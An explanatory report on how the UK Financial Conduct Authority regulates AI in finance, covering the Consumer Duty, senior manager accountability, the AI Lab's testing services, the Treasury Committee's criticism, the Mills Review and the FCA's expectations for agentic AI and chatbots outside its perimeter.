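# Assessments and criticisms of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's approach to AI

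## What the FCA does about AI, and the case for it

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers and behave in markets. It oversees around 50,000 firms, from high-street banks and insurers to payday lenders and small advice businesses. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The FCA's main objectives are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of markets and promote competition. Its secondary objective is to support economic growth.

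AI is already common in the firms the FCA regulates. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in the speech *AI for growth* (2025) that 75% of firms in a survey the FCA ran with the Bank of England had adopted some form of AI, mostly for internal work that customers never see.

The FCA has written no rules specifically for AI. It applies its existing rules to whatever technology a firm uses, and it runs services that help firms test AI systems. Much of the industry likes this approach. Some firms and MPs find it too vague, and consumer advocates and academics think it leaves the public exposed to harm.

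### The rules that do the work

The FCA practises principles-based regulation, which means it sets the outcomes firms must reach and lets them choose how to reach them. Two sets of rules and one legal boundary matter most for AI.

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If a bank's AI assistant keeps redirecting struggling borrowers who ask for help without giving them any, the bank is accountable under the Duty, even though no employee wrote the replies.

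The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals in a financial firm answerable for what happens in their area. If a lender's AI model turns down creditworthy applicants for bad reasons, the FCA can ask what the executive in charge of lending did to prevent it.

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not. An authorised adviser's chatbot that answers pension questions is inside it, while a general-purpose chatbot that answers the same questions is usually outside.

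The approach took shape over about four years:

- October 2022: the FCA and the Bank of England published a discussion paper asking how existing financial rules apply to AI.
- April 2024: the FCA's AI Update matched those rules to the government's five principles for AI, which cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress.
- October 2024: the FCA launched the AI Lab, a group of innovation services for firms working with AI.
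- Summer and autumn 2025: it opened two testing services within the Lab, the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing.
- 20 January 2026: the Treasury Committee, the House of Commons committee that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, published a report criticising the regulators for waiting to see what happens.
- July 2026: the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI's long-term effect on retail finance that it had commissioned from Sheldon Mills. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) noted that it followed the MPs' criticism.
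- 19 October 2026: the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from the AI Lab.
- 24 November 2026: it set out its expectations for agentic AI, meaning AI that takes actions towards a goal with little human direction, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Some of these products may need authorisation at launch and others may grow into needing it, as Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reported.

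The FCA still does not plan to introduce new rules for AI. Alex Smith, its head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, wrote in June 2026 that "we are not going to introduce new regulations for AI", in a blog post covered by the trade publication FOW (2026). In October Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that it would not press for legislative change either, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Agentic AI may make this position harder to maintain. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework covering how an AI agent proves its identity, what authority a customer can delegate to it, and who is accountable for what it does. The framework could introduce new rules or explain the existing ones in more detail.

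### The argument for relying on existing rules

Rusu said in her 2025 speech that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime give the FCA "enough regulatory bite" without an AI rulebook. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) contains a fuller version of this argument, from an October 2025 hearing at which MPs questioned Rusu, her colleague David Geale, and two witnesses from the Bank of England.

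Much of the case rests on how fast AI is changing. Geale, who runs payments and digital finance at the FCA, argued that prescriptive rules would therefore miss things, whereas a duty to produce good outcomes would still apply as the technology changed. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that the approach is predictable, because a firm that swaps one technology for another knows that the expectations on it have stayed the same. He also said that regulators could drop their neutrality about technology if something specific called for it.

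Rusu gave the example of credit, where she said other jurisdictions had classed AI decisions as high-risk and the FCA had since seen compelling cases of AI giving borrowers better results. Someone from a postcode with a bad record might use other data to show a steady, well-paid job. If the FCA had written a similar rule, it might now be thinking about changing it. The example is slightly weaker than she suggested, because the European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but only imposes extra duties on it, so her borrower could still get the loan. Her broader point, that a list of risky uses takes a long time to amend once it is in law, still holds.

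Under the existing rules, a firm cannot avoid liability by blaming its AI. Geale told the committee that "I did not understand it" is no defence. That is a strict position, given that only 34% of managers in the regulators' survey felt they fully understood the models they used. FCA supervisors look at what a product was meant to do and for whom, what customers actually got, and what controls the firm put in place. They do not read the model's code. Complaints and ombudsman cases help them find problems. Geale said the FCA had already used these powers against a provider of high-cost short-term credit that did not adequately understand its own algorithm.

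The law firm HFW, in *AI in financial services* (2026), considers what happens if a firm uses AI to personalise its products and disadvantaged customers end up with nothing suitable. The Consumer Duty's requirements on customer support and the FCA's rules on product design still apply, whether a person or a model made the decision.

This is a good argument about what the FCA is able to do, but there is much less evidence of what it has done. When asked, Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management was not on top of its AI. He also knew of no concluded enforcement action against a firm for failing to explain its decisions to consumers as the Duty requires. He pointed instead to savings accounts, where pressure from supervisors had got banks to explain their rates better without any formal penalty. That example shows the method working on a familiar problem with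 visible numbers. Geale also conceded that his staff would not spot a rogue piece of data going into a model. They would look for its effects on outcomes, and by then some customers would already have felt them.

Supporters also say that detailed rules would slow down useful products. They often cite the advice gap, the large number of people who never get financial advice because it costs too much or puts them off. TheCityUK's *FCA Review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a submission to the Mills Review, describes AI tools that could give these people cheap support at any hour. It also argues that if regulated services are full of pop-ups and risk warnings while an unregulated chatbot just answers the question, people will use the chatbot and lose the protections that the warnings were meant to support.

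The strength of this argument depends on what is holding firms back now. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told MPs that roughly 70% of AI workloads in the survey were low-impact. Rusu said that technology chiefs kept asking her whether they were allowed to build applications for consumers at all. So firms were hesitating even though the UK had no AI-specific financial rules. Geale's explanation was that senior managers know they are "on the hook". If he is right, the personal liability that makes the approach safe is also one reason adoption is slow, and the lack of an AI rulebook does not remove that liability.

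### Who agrees, and what they want

Most of the outside support comes from organisations that represent or advise regulated firms. They know the rules well, but they or their clients would also bear the cost of complying with new ones.

The Personal Finance Society (PFS), a professional body for financial advisers, is part of the Chartered Insurance Institute (CII). In the CII's *PFS welcomes Treasury Select Committee's report on AI in financial services*, the society's policy director, Matthew Connell, argued that good governance and processes can deal with the risks of AI without AI-specific regulation, and that the FCA can hold firms to this through its existing requirement for adequate systems and controls. He also wanted the FCA to act against promotions that pass off AI-generated guidance as advice, because users of such tools get no qualified adviser and cannot take a complaint to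 the Financial Ombudsman Service. This is a fair consumer-protection concern, but acting on it would also help his members, who compete with chatbots.

HFW advises businesses in the sectors that the FCA oversees, including insurance. It cited the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body that recommended flexible, outcome-based approaches to AI in 2024, and an industry policy group that warned prescriptive rules might be out of date by the time they were written. HFW also noted that the Treasury Committee, despite its criticisms, did not ask for a separate AI regime. The FCA is therefore not alone with the industry in seeing no need for a British AI rulebook for finance.

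TheCityUK lobbies for UK-based financial and related professional services, and says it promotes policies to make them more competitive. The law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote TheCityUK's submission based on interviews with members, including large retail banks, insurers, investment platforms and wealth managers. The members interviewed regard the outcomes-based approach as an advantage over more prescriptive regimes. Some wanted the FCA to publish non-binding examples of how the rules apply to particular uses of AI, but others feared that examples would become checklists.

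On technology companies, however, TheCityUK asks for "same service, same regulation", so that a chatbot provider offering something close to financial advice would face requirements comparable to a bank's. It accepts that this may need legislation. TheCityUK therefore opposes new AI rules for its own members but wants the existing rules to apply more widely. These positions are consistent, but the second goes further than the FCA's stated position in October 2026.

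The Investment Association, the trade body for investment managers, often appears among the supporters, though there is less evidence of its support. After the Mills Review came out, John Allan, who heads the association's innovation and operations unit, welcomed the FCA's commitment to secure the perimeter, expand the AI Lab and build AI tools for supervision, according to International Adviser. The association's members stand to gain from all three. Allan did not address the FCA's decision not to write AI rules in his published comment.

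### How the AI Lab works

Firms deal with the FCA directly through the Lab's testing services. One of these, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for firms still experimenting. The FCA gives them computing power, software from the chip company Nvidia, and synthetic data, which imitates real records, including patterns of fraud. A small company can then build and test a fraud detector without first persuading a bank to share its customers' transactions. The second group of firms in the sandbox was also due to get access to Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic, according to Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox to expand AI testing* (2026).

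AI Live Testing comes next, when a system is nearly ready for customers. The firm runs the system in real conditions, while FCA staff and Advai, a London AI-testing company, help work out how to evaluate it, how to monitor it once it is live and who should be responsible for it. Rusu told MPs about a firm that wants to turn a typed chatbot into one that holds a conversation. During testing, the firm would limit what the chatbot may answer, so that it declines to advise customers on their personal situations. All of this is voluntary, and no firm has to pass a test before launching an AI product.

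The FCA named seven firms for the first Live Testing cohort, which started in October 2025: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Their projects included debt resolution, financial advice and complaints handling. The FCA opened applications for a second cohort on 19 January 2026 (Towers, 2026) and chose eight firms: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and, for a second time, Scottish Widows (FCA, 2026). This cohort began in April, and its work includes payments made by AI agents and checks for money laundering.

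That makes fourteen different firms out of some 50,000. The number is small because the FCA had planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each. It understates the service's reach, because a handful of the participants serve millions of customers between them. But far more firms applied than were accepted. By October 2025 more than 132 firms had applied to the Supercharged Sandbox and more than 50 to Live Testing, so the first Live Testing cohort took about one in seven applicants.

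Bobby Dean, a member of the Treasury Committee, was concerned that if firms feel safer launching a product after testing it with the regulator, those left out may hold back. He asked Rusu whether more money would let the FCA accept more firms. She said not necessarily. She had kept acceptance to the FCA's innovation services at around 30% for four years because she wanted strong applications with a real benefit to the market, and the FCA would publish what it learned so that others could use it.

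Much therefore depends on what the FCA publishes. The October 2026 paper on good and poor practice drew on both testing services, and in November the FCA (2026) launched an online collection of real examples of AI adoption. The FCA has not yet published the formal evaluation of Live Testing. It promised one at the end of a process lasting about twelve months, and now expects to publish it in the first quarter of 2027, after the second cohort finishes.

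### Praise, demand and results

The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), which covers 67 responses, is the fullest record of opinion on Live Testing. Respondents welcomed the idea. Many firms said that their AI projects worked as demonstrations and then stalled, partly because nobody was sure what the regulator would accept. They hoped that testing alongside the FCA would help them put these projects into use. Others liked the chance to see how a model behaves with real customers and untidy data.

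This praise is limited evidence for two reasons. Only fifteen of the responses came from regulated firms. The other 52 came from a mixed group that included universities, civil society organisations, consultancies, AI specialists and compliance-software companies, some of which had an obvious commercial interest in more AI testing. Every respondent was also commenting on a proposal, because the first firms did not start until after the summary was published.

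The same document records doubts about how much testing can establish. A few respondents thought the most capable models were also the hardest to validate, and respondents noted that a model can behave very differently in use from how it behaved in earlier tests. A small number pointed out that firms increasingly link several models together, so testing each one alone misses how they interact. Some also wanted the service kept separate from ordinary supervision, presumably so that a firm could admit to a problem without inviting an investigation.

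In *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026), the FCA reported that 37% of applications to its Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways involved AI, up from 31% in 2025, and that 92% of the firms using these services were first-time users. Both services are older and broader than the AI Lab's two testing schemes. The figures show that firms want the FCA's help, but they don't measure whether that help makes products safer or gets them to customers sooner.

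Independent research exists on the older Regulatory Sandbox, which opened in 2016 and lets firms try new financial products under FCA supervision. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, found in 2020 that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, relative to firms that did not enter. However, the study predates the AI Lab by four years, and the amount of capital raised is weak evidence of how customers fared.

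The 2027 evaluation could be more informative if it tracked how many of the fourteen firms put their systems into service after testing, what went wrong, and whether complaints rose or fell. Even then, it would be difficult to compare these firms with others, because the FCA picked the applicants that looked most promising.

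## The complaint that firms cannot tell what the rules require

The FCA's testing services reach only a few firms. The rest have to work out from the existing rulebook what they may do with AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote, in an analysis republished by LawFuel as *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), that firms welcome the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but have struggled to see how the existing rules apply in new and untested situations. These firms want the FCA to explain what the existing rules require of them.

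### The Treasury Committee's inquiry

The Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions and held four oral evidence sessions. Its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, concluded that the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

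The MPs had voiced this worry at the Treasury Committee's hearing with the regulators in October 2025. Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, asked whether the FCA and the Bank of England were "waiting for something to go wrong before you act". Her colleague Chris Coghlan recalled auditing an investment bank's models of complex debt products in New York in 2007, a year before the financial crisis. He said he had no idea what was in the models and was fairly sure almost nobody at the bank did either. When the report came out, Hillier said "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident, in a statement that the law firm Burges Salmon reproduced.

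HFW summarised the committee's three main recommendations. Two, on stress tests and on outside technology suppliers, mostly concern financial stability. The third was that the FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers are accountable for when AI causes harm.

A parliamentary committee cannot impose legal obligations, so the FCA was free to refuse. The committee also asked for little, given how severe its verdict was. If waiting does expose the public to serious harm, a clearer explanation of the existing rules may not prevent it.

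### What firms told MPs

The complaint is strongest on senior managers' accountability. Innovate Finance, which represents financial technology companies, said in its written evidence that managers must understand the risks in their area, but that some AI models produce results nobody can fully explain. Omar Salem argued in the newspaper City AM that the FCA's approach shifts the burden to firms.

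The regulators' survey supports the first point. Jonathan Hall, of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that 46% of respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used.

Trade bodies sounded calmer in person at the Treasury Committee's first session, in May 2025. Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance, which represents banks, said many of AI's risks were not new, though AI could amplify them. John Glen, a Conservative MP, asked whether firms would be tempted to use AI profiling to screen out expensive customers without anyone knowing. Mackintosh replied that a new tool should not change how a firm behaves. "It should not, but we also know it clearly could," Glen said. David Otudeko of the Association of British Insurers said his members wanted to understand the risks of generative AI fully before adopting it.

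Hillier later summed up what financial institutions had told the committee as "Nothing to see here", though she said she might be mischaracterising them. By her account, the industry told the committee in person that it had the risks under control, while some of its written evidence described real difficulty with the rules. Both could be true, since a firm can be confident in its model and still doubt that the FCA would agree. But firms also have an interest in asking for guidance, because they could point to it if a product went wrong.

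### An example: a refused loan

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies online for a £6,000 loan to replace her van. The lender uses a model it bought from a software company. The model rejects her application within seconds, and nobody at the lender can say exactly why.

Lenders may turn people down and have to check that borrowers can afford to repay, so the refusal alone is not a breach. But the Consumer Duty requires the lender to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need, and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The lender should therefore know who its loans are meant for and test whether the model serves those people. If it finds that the model keeps rejecting self-employed applicants who would have repaid, it has to act. Equality law and data protection law, which the FCA did not write, also apply.

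The lender is responsible for the refusal, even though another company built the model, and a named senior manager there has to answer for it. Hillier suggested at the October hearing that this would usually be the chief executive or the chief risk officer. David Geale, the FCA's head of payments and digital finance, said it could also be the head of the business unit, depending on where the technology was used. He doubted that the FCA needed a new senior manager role for AI, because the existing framework already covered AI.

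So far the rules work reasonably well. The lender will find it harder to get answers to four practical questions.

Hall said that the riskier the use of a model, the better the manager must understand it. That understanding has to be almost complete where the risk is material, but can be looser where the risk is small. He contrasted an AI research assistant with an AI that trades in markets. The test is sensible, but it doesn't specify whose risk counts. A £6,000 loan that hardly matters to a large bank may decide whether the electrician can keep working.

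John Grady, a Labour MP, asked how the FCA would judge whether an AI decision was transparent enough. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's data chief, said that it would depend on the use. A lender, she said, would need to record which variables best predicted a credit decision and check that the results matched its expectations. Her answer covered what the lender should record, but not how much it should tell the applicant. "Your income is too irregular" might help an applicant more than a list of forty variables, but it might also misdescribe how the model works.

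The FCA talked to around 140 firms during 2025 and found that they also had trouble telling how thoroughly they must check their AI suppliers. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the regulator called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether supplier-led AI activities fit their own risk frameworks. It published these findings in April 2026 but added no new expectations.

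Firms may be unsure when an updated model needs testing again. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told MPs that knowing when a model has changed is one of the most difficult parts of controlling it. An update from a lender's software company could change overnight who gets a loan, and the lender might not notice until weeks later.

### Is "I did not understand it" a good enough answer?

When Grady asked whether senior managers properly understood the risks, Geale replied that "I did not understand it" is no defence. But most of the firms that complain already accept that they are accountable. They want to know what they have to do to meet that responsibility.

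Geale went on to say that managers should understand what they are deploying, "or you should understand what you are seeking to achieve". These are very different standards. Hall told the same hearing that nobody fully understands what happens inside these models, so managers who had to understand the workings could hardly use the most advanced ones at all. A careful manager can meet the second standard by understanding the goal and testing the results. Geale's other answers were mostly about testing outcomes, which suggests that he meant something closer to the second.

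Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, the test is whether a manager took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Many laws use such open standards, and businesses usually learn what they mean from decided cases, but there are hardly any about AI. Even Geale's example of the high-cost lender was, he said, "not necessarily around AI". The firms' complaint is therefore fair on this point. Enforcement cases would reduce the uncertainty, as would guidance, which firms understandably prefer.

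### Firms disagree about the remedy

In its submission to the Mills Review, TheCityUK asked for "targeted clarity" on how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules apply to particular uses of AI. It was most concerned about complicated supply chains and unregulated technology providers. Some members wanted non-binding examples, but others insisted that any clarification should respond to a clearly defined problem, backed by evidence.

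That caution fits with the fear of checklists among TheCityUK's members, and published examples could easily become checklists. Geale told MPs that a dedicated AI risk committee could be an example of good practice. If the FCA published that example, a credit broker with twelve staff might feel obliged to set up a committee even though no rule required one, and a supervisor might ask why if it didn't.

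More documents do not always make the rules clearer either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had produced material relevant to AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools. A small firm has to work out which of these documents bind it before it can apply them.

### How the FCA responded

The Treasury Committee published the responses to its report, including the FCA's, on 16 April 2026. The FCA agreed to give firms more guidance, but it did not agree to write AI rules. In June, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FCA Outlines AI Strategy Shaped by Industry Engagement* (2026), the FCA promised examples of good and poor practice on AI governance, model testing, fairness to customers and explainability. It also invited firms to send in their uses of AI, the obstacles they had met and the risks they saw emerging.

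The Mills Review followed in July with seven recommendations. It left the Consumer Duty and the senior managers' rules as they were, but the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer at TLT, said that as AI moves from helping people to acting on their behalf, the question "who is responsible?" becomes harder to answer and more important to get right.

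The FCA published its good and poor practice paper on 19 October, about ten weeks before the committee's deadline. The Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel identified three areas of focus:

- **The Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers.** This corresponds to the committee's first request, on how consumer protection rules apply to AI.
- **Governance and accountability.** This corresponds to the second request, on the responsibility of senior managers.
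- **Operational resilience**, which means a firm's ability to keep its services running when something fails. The committee's request for guidance did not mention this, but it matters to any firm that buys its AI from someone else. The FCA sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, reported.

### What the October paper is worth

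The FCA issued the paper as "good and poor practice", not as a set of rules. It uses this type of publication in other areas too. Its examples on product design are meant to help firms learn from each other and do not introduce new requirements, according to a summary by the trade association NPA. To take action against a lender that ignored an example in the AI paper, the FCA would still have to show that the lender had breached the Consumer Duty or another existing requirement.

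In practice the examples carry more weight than that. Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to look harder at firms' use of AI. It advised firms to compare each of their AI uses with the good and poor practices, and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. This advice, which appeared on LawFuel 11 days after the paper came out, resembles the checklists that some members of TheCityUK had feared.

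Firms also have reason to take the advice seriously, because lawyers have warned that the FCA is ready to use supervision and enforcement against AI failings it has detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. Enforcement on that scale would be a big change from October 2025, when Geale could not name any AI-specific intervention. It would also start to produce the cases firms need to learn what "reasonable steps" means. So far it is only a prediction, and the lawyers making it have a financial interest because they are paid to prepare clients for enforcement.

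The trade reaction was positive but general. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone called the findings a reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass". He added that insurers now use AI across their whole business, so they will have to distinguish between different uses and put suitable controls on each, which is good advice but probably not new to most insurers.

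The FCA met the committee's deadline and covered both subjects the committee had asked about. The paper's examples come from real firms, so they are likely to be practical. It is harder to call the paper comprehensive, because the examples can only draw on what the FCA has already seen, and firms were mostly unsure about new situations.

This format is particularly limited on the accountability of senior managers. An example can show an executive what a well-run firm does, but a manager worried about personal liability also wants to know the minimum the FCA would accept. Most firms will fall somewhere in the wide range between the good example and the poor one, and the FCA would need a more formal standard or a series of decided cases to set a minimum within that range. The paper therefore probably addresses the committee's first request better than its second.

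### The statement on agentic AI

The FCA's statement of 24 November on agentic AI is more specific about accountability. Albu reported that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers whether they built the system or bought it. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls they need to manage those risks in real time and under stress.

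This is a more usable standard than the one Geale gave MPs, because a manager can meet it without knowing how the model works internally. For the refused loan, the executive would have to know what the model can decide alone, how it might go wrong and how to stop it. The FCA wrote this standard for AI agents, so a lender can apply it to an ordinary credit-scoring model but cannot be sure that a supervisor would accept it.

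On other points, the statement leaves firms with more questions. The FCA says they should prepare for customers who send AI agents to deal with them, by working out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on if they did, but the statement does not specify whether firms may accept such payments.

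Consent is a difficult case. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways of giving an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or letting the agent act within limits set in advance. Suppose a customer tells her agent to find car insurance for under £500, and it buys a policy that does not cover driving to work. If she approved the purchase, there is at least a record of what she agreed to. But if she only set the price limit, the agent followed her instructions and still bought the wrong policy. The insurer, the bank that made the payment and the company that built the agent could each reasonably argue that one of the others should pay.

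Technology companies face a similar problem with authorisation. The FCA told them that calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them, and that they must check whether their agents carry out activities such as payment services, credit broking or financial advice. They have to check again whenever they add functions to a product.

The FCA plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, where firms, technology providers and policymakers will work on these questions. The FCA may find that examples are not enough. Rusu told MPs in October 2025 that she would not rule out the FCA ever needing AI regulation. Such regulation could plausibly start with payments by agents, because a firm can decide alone how to test a credit model but not who pays when an agent makes a mistake involving three companies.

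## The complaint that consumers are left exposed

Clearer guidance helps firms that want to follow the rules, but it does less for customers who never find out that a model treated them unfairly, and nothing for people who took advice from a company outside the regulatory perimeter. Consumer groups and academics have raised both problems, and many FCA-regulated firms agree with them about the second.

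### The early case for precaution

The Finance Innovation Lab, a charity, and the Financial Inclusion Centre, a think-tank, called for tougher regulation in November 2023, four months after the Consumer Duty came into force. In *AI in Financial Services*, Fagleman, Griffiths and McAteer (2023) wanted a precautionary approach to "get ahead of innovation". The FCA judges a lender's model mainly by its results, whereas a precautionary regulator would expect the lender to deal with plausible risks in advance, even if they were unproven.

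The three doubted that innovation would help the public by itself. They thought the gains might go mostly to people banks already served well, while others faced worse exclusion and weaker protection. They also wanted charities and the public to have much more say, partly to stop large technology and finance companies from capturing the regulators. The two organisations later gave evidence to the Treasury Committee's inquiry.

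Their 2023 report drew on published research and interviews with eight people, including James Daley of the consumer group Fairer Finance. It mostly describes what could go wrong, so it is evidence of risk rather than harm. Its starkest warning was that the immediate danger from AI was a new financial crash. None has followed in three years, but crashes are so rare that this is weak evidence against the warning. The report's demand for a larger public voice has held up better. The FCA has a statutory panel that represents consumers, but banks and insurers can afford to pay people to answer every consultation, and most charities can't.

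### Unfair prices that nobody can see

Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford, Neil Lawrence of the University of Cambridge and Galina Andreeva of the University of Edinburgh appeared before the Treasury Committee on 24 June 2025. The session covered opaque credit and insurance decisions and the people they might exclude.

An insurer can leave ethnicity out of its data and still charge people from ethnic minorities more, because postcode or occupation can act as a proxy for ethnicity. Mills (2026) warned in *The Mills Review* that this becomes harder to control as firms use larger datasets and more complex models.

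The best-known British evidence comes from car insurance. In 2022 the charity Citizens Advice looked at 18,000 insurance costs reported by people who came to it for help with debt. People of colour paid about £250 a year more than white people on average. The charity then collected quotes as a mystery shopper. Changing the customer's name made no significant difference, but quotes were at least £280 higher in areas where most residents were people of colour.

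The charity's research is evidence of unequal prices, but it does not show that AI caused them, since insurers set prices by postcode long before they used machine learning. Insurers also say that they never use ethnicity to set prices, and they hold claims records that the charity could not check. The research is also older than the Consumer Duty, so it cannot show whether the FCA's current rules work.

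It does point to a weakness in how the FCA finds problems, because the regulator relies partly on complaints. A driver who gets a high quote cannot know what the same insurer would charge someone similar two miles away, so she is unlikely to complain. The FCA can ask the insurer to compare its prices across areas, and the Duty gives it good grounds to do so, but a supervisor has to think of asking.

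A perfectly accurate model could also price people out of insurance. Several organisations told Mills that more precise pricing could weaken risk pooling, in which customers with low risks pay slightly more so that people with high risks can afford cover. A model that accurately predicts which houses on a street will flood may leave their owners with no affordable policy. The Consumer Duty does not oblige an insurer to cover everyone, so better enforcement by the FCA would not solve this. It is for the government to decide who should bear the cost.

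### A pension question for a chatbot

Suppose a 58-year-old office manager in Leeds earns £30,000 a year and has £120,000 in a pension pot. She wants to clear her mortgage, so she asks a general-purpose chatbot if she can take the whole pot at once. It correctly tells her that she can and that a quarter of the money is tax-free, but it does not ask about her salary. She withdraws the money, and because the other £90,000 counts as income for that year, she pays about £36,000 in extra income tax.

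An authorised adviser could make the same mistake, but she would then have much better ways to put it right:

| | Authorised adviser | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Before a recommendation | Must check that it suits her circumstances | No FCA duty to check |
| Standard of conduct | Consumer Duty and other FCA rules | General consumer law |
| If the advice is bad | She can complain to the firm, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free | She can complain to the company, then perhaps sue |
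| If the company goes bust | The Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay her | The scheme does not cover her |

She has some protection. Her pension provider is an authorised firm and has to warn her about the risks before it pays out. Mills said consumer law may also help in some cases, though he cited a 2025 Law Commission paper which found that the law's effectiveness can depend on the context.

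Most people in her position would not have seen an adviser anyway. Only about 9% of UK adults receive regulated financial advice in a year, so the chatbot often replaces a web search or a guess. A good chatbot might well have asked about her salary. The stronger complaint is that people do not know what protection they are giving up. In a survey for the Mills Review, only 40% of respondents correctly said that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose AI tool gave them bad financial advice. The FCA also surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated.

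### How much harm has there been?

Debt advisers told Mills about clients who had first asked a general-purpose AI service for help and received wrong information. The advisers then had to persuade them to take a safer course, which is hard because people tend to keep believing a mistake after it is corrected. Consumer groups reported several cases of people making poor financial decisions based on such answers.

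These reports are the clearest evidence of actual harm from AI, but Mills did not say how many cases there were or how much money people lost. His survey gives a rough idea of how many people might be exposed. Among those who had looked for debt advice in the past year, 45% had used AI, though this group was only about 100 people, or 2% of the sample, so the true figure could be quite different. Among those who had shopped around for a pension or other retirement savings, 29% had used AI.

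In 2025 the consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and other consumer matters to six AI tools and scored their answers between 55% and 71%. One question gave the annual limit for tax-free savings in an ISA as £25,000, when it is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error, so someone who followed their answers could have broken the tax rules. The companies have since replaced those models with much better ones, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a chatbot gets such questions wrong today.

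The FCA's rules mostly don't apply to these companies, so neither kind of evidence shows the FCA failing to enforce them. Critics argue that it has accepted this limit too readily.

### Is the chatbot already giving regulated advice?

The FCA holds that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably come within it. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argued that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". He is a solicitor who writes for financial advisers, and they compete with chatbots.

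UK financial regulation covers activities, whoever carries them out. Mills wrote that the FCA can regulate a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" that does something requiring authorisation. Regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. If a consumer types in her age, savings and mortgage, and a chatbot recommends a particular pension fund, that looks a lot like regulated advice. The recommendation seems to matter more than the company's purpose in building the chatbot.

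However, a company needs authorisation only if it carries out the activity "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. A chatbot company could argue that it sells a general writing and research tool, and that its customers choose to ask about pensions. Fatchett accepts that there are "genuine legal complications". The company's argument would be weaker if the company took commission from pension firms or charged for a money-management feature.

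Professional Adviser reported in October 2026 that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's data chief, had acknowledged that the boundary is blurring. A court ruling would settle the legal point, but someone would have to bring a case first.

### What the Mills Review found

Sheldon Mills was an executive director of the FCA when its board asked him to lead the review, which looked ahead to 2030 and beyond. His team received 140 written submissions and met firms, consumer groups, academics and foreign regulators. FCA researchers ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds in March 2026. In April the research company Yonder ran an online survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts, using quotas to match the population.

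Mills concluded that the existing framework was sound but would come under strain as AI systems acted more independently. He recommended that the FCA consider seven steps:

- secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, starting with a review of general-purpose AI tools;
- coordinate more closely with other regulators in the UK and abroad;
- monitor the move to autonomous AI and adapt the regulatory framework to it;
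- expand the AI Lab so that it can assess AI models and systems itself;
- lay the foundations for AI agents in finance, including identity, consent and liability;
- use AI to supervise firms and spot risks that cross the whole market;
- develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage money.

The review's best-known finding is that 20% of respondents would definitely or probably use AI that acts by itself within goals they set. The FCA put this at 11 million adults. Support was higher for AI that asks permission each time (30%) and for AI that only makes recommendations (36%).

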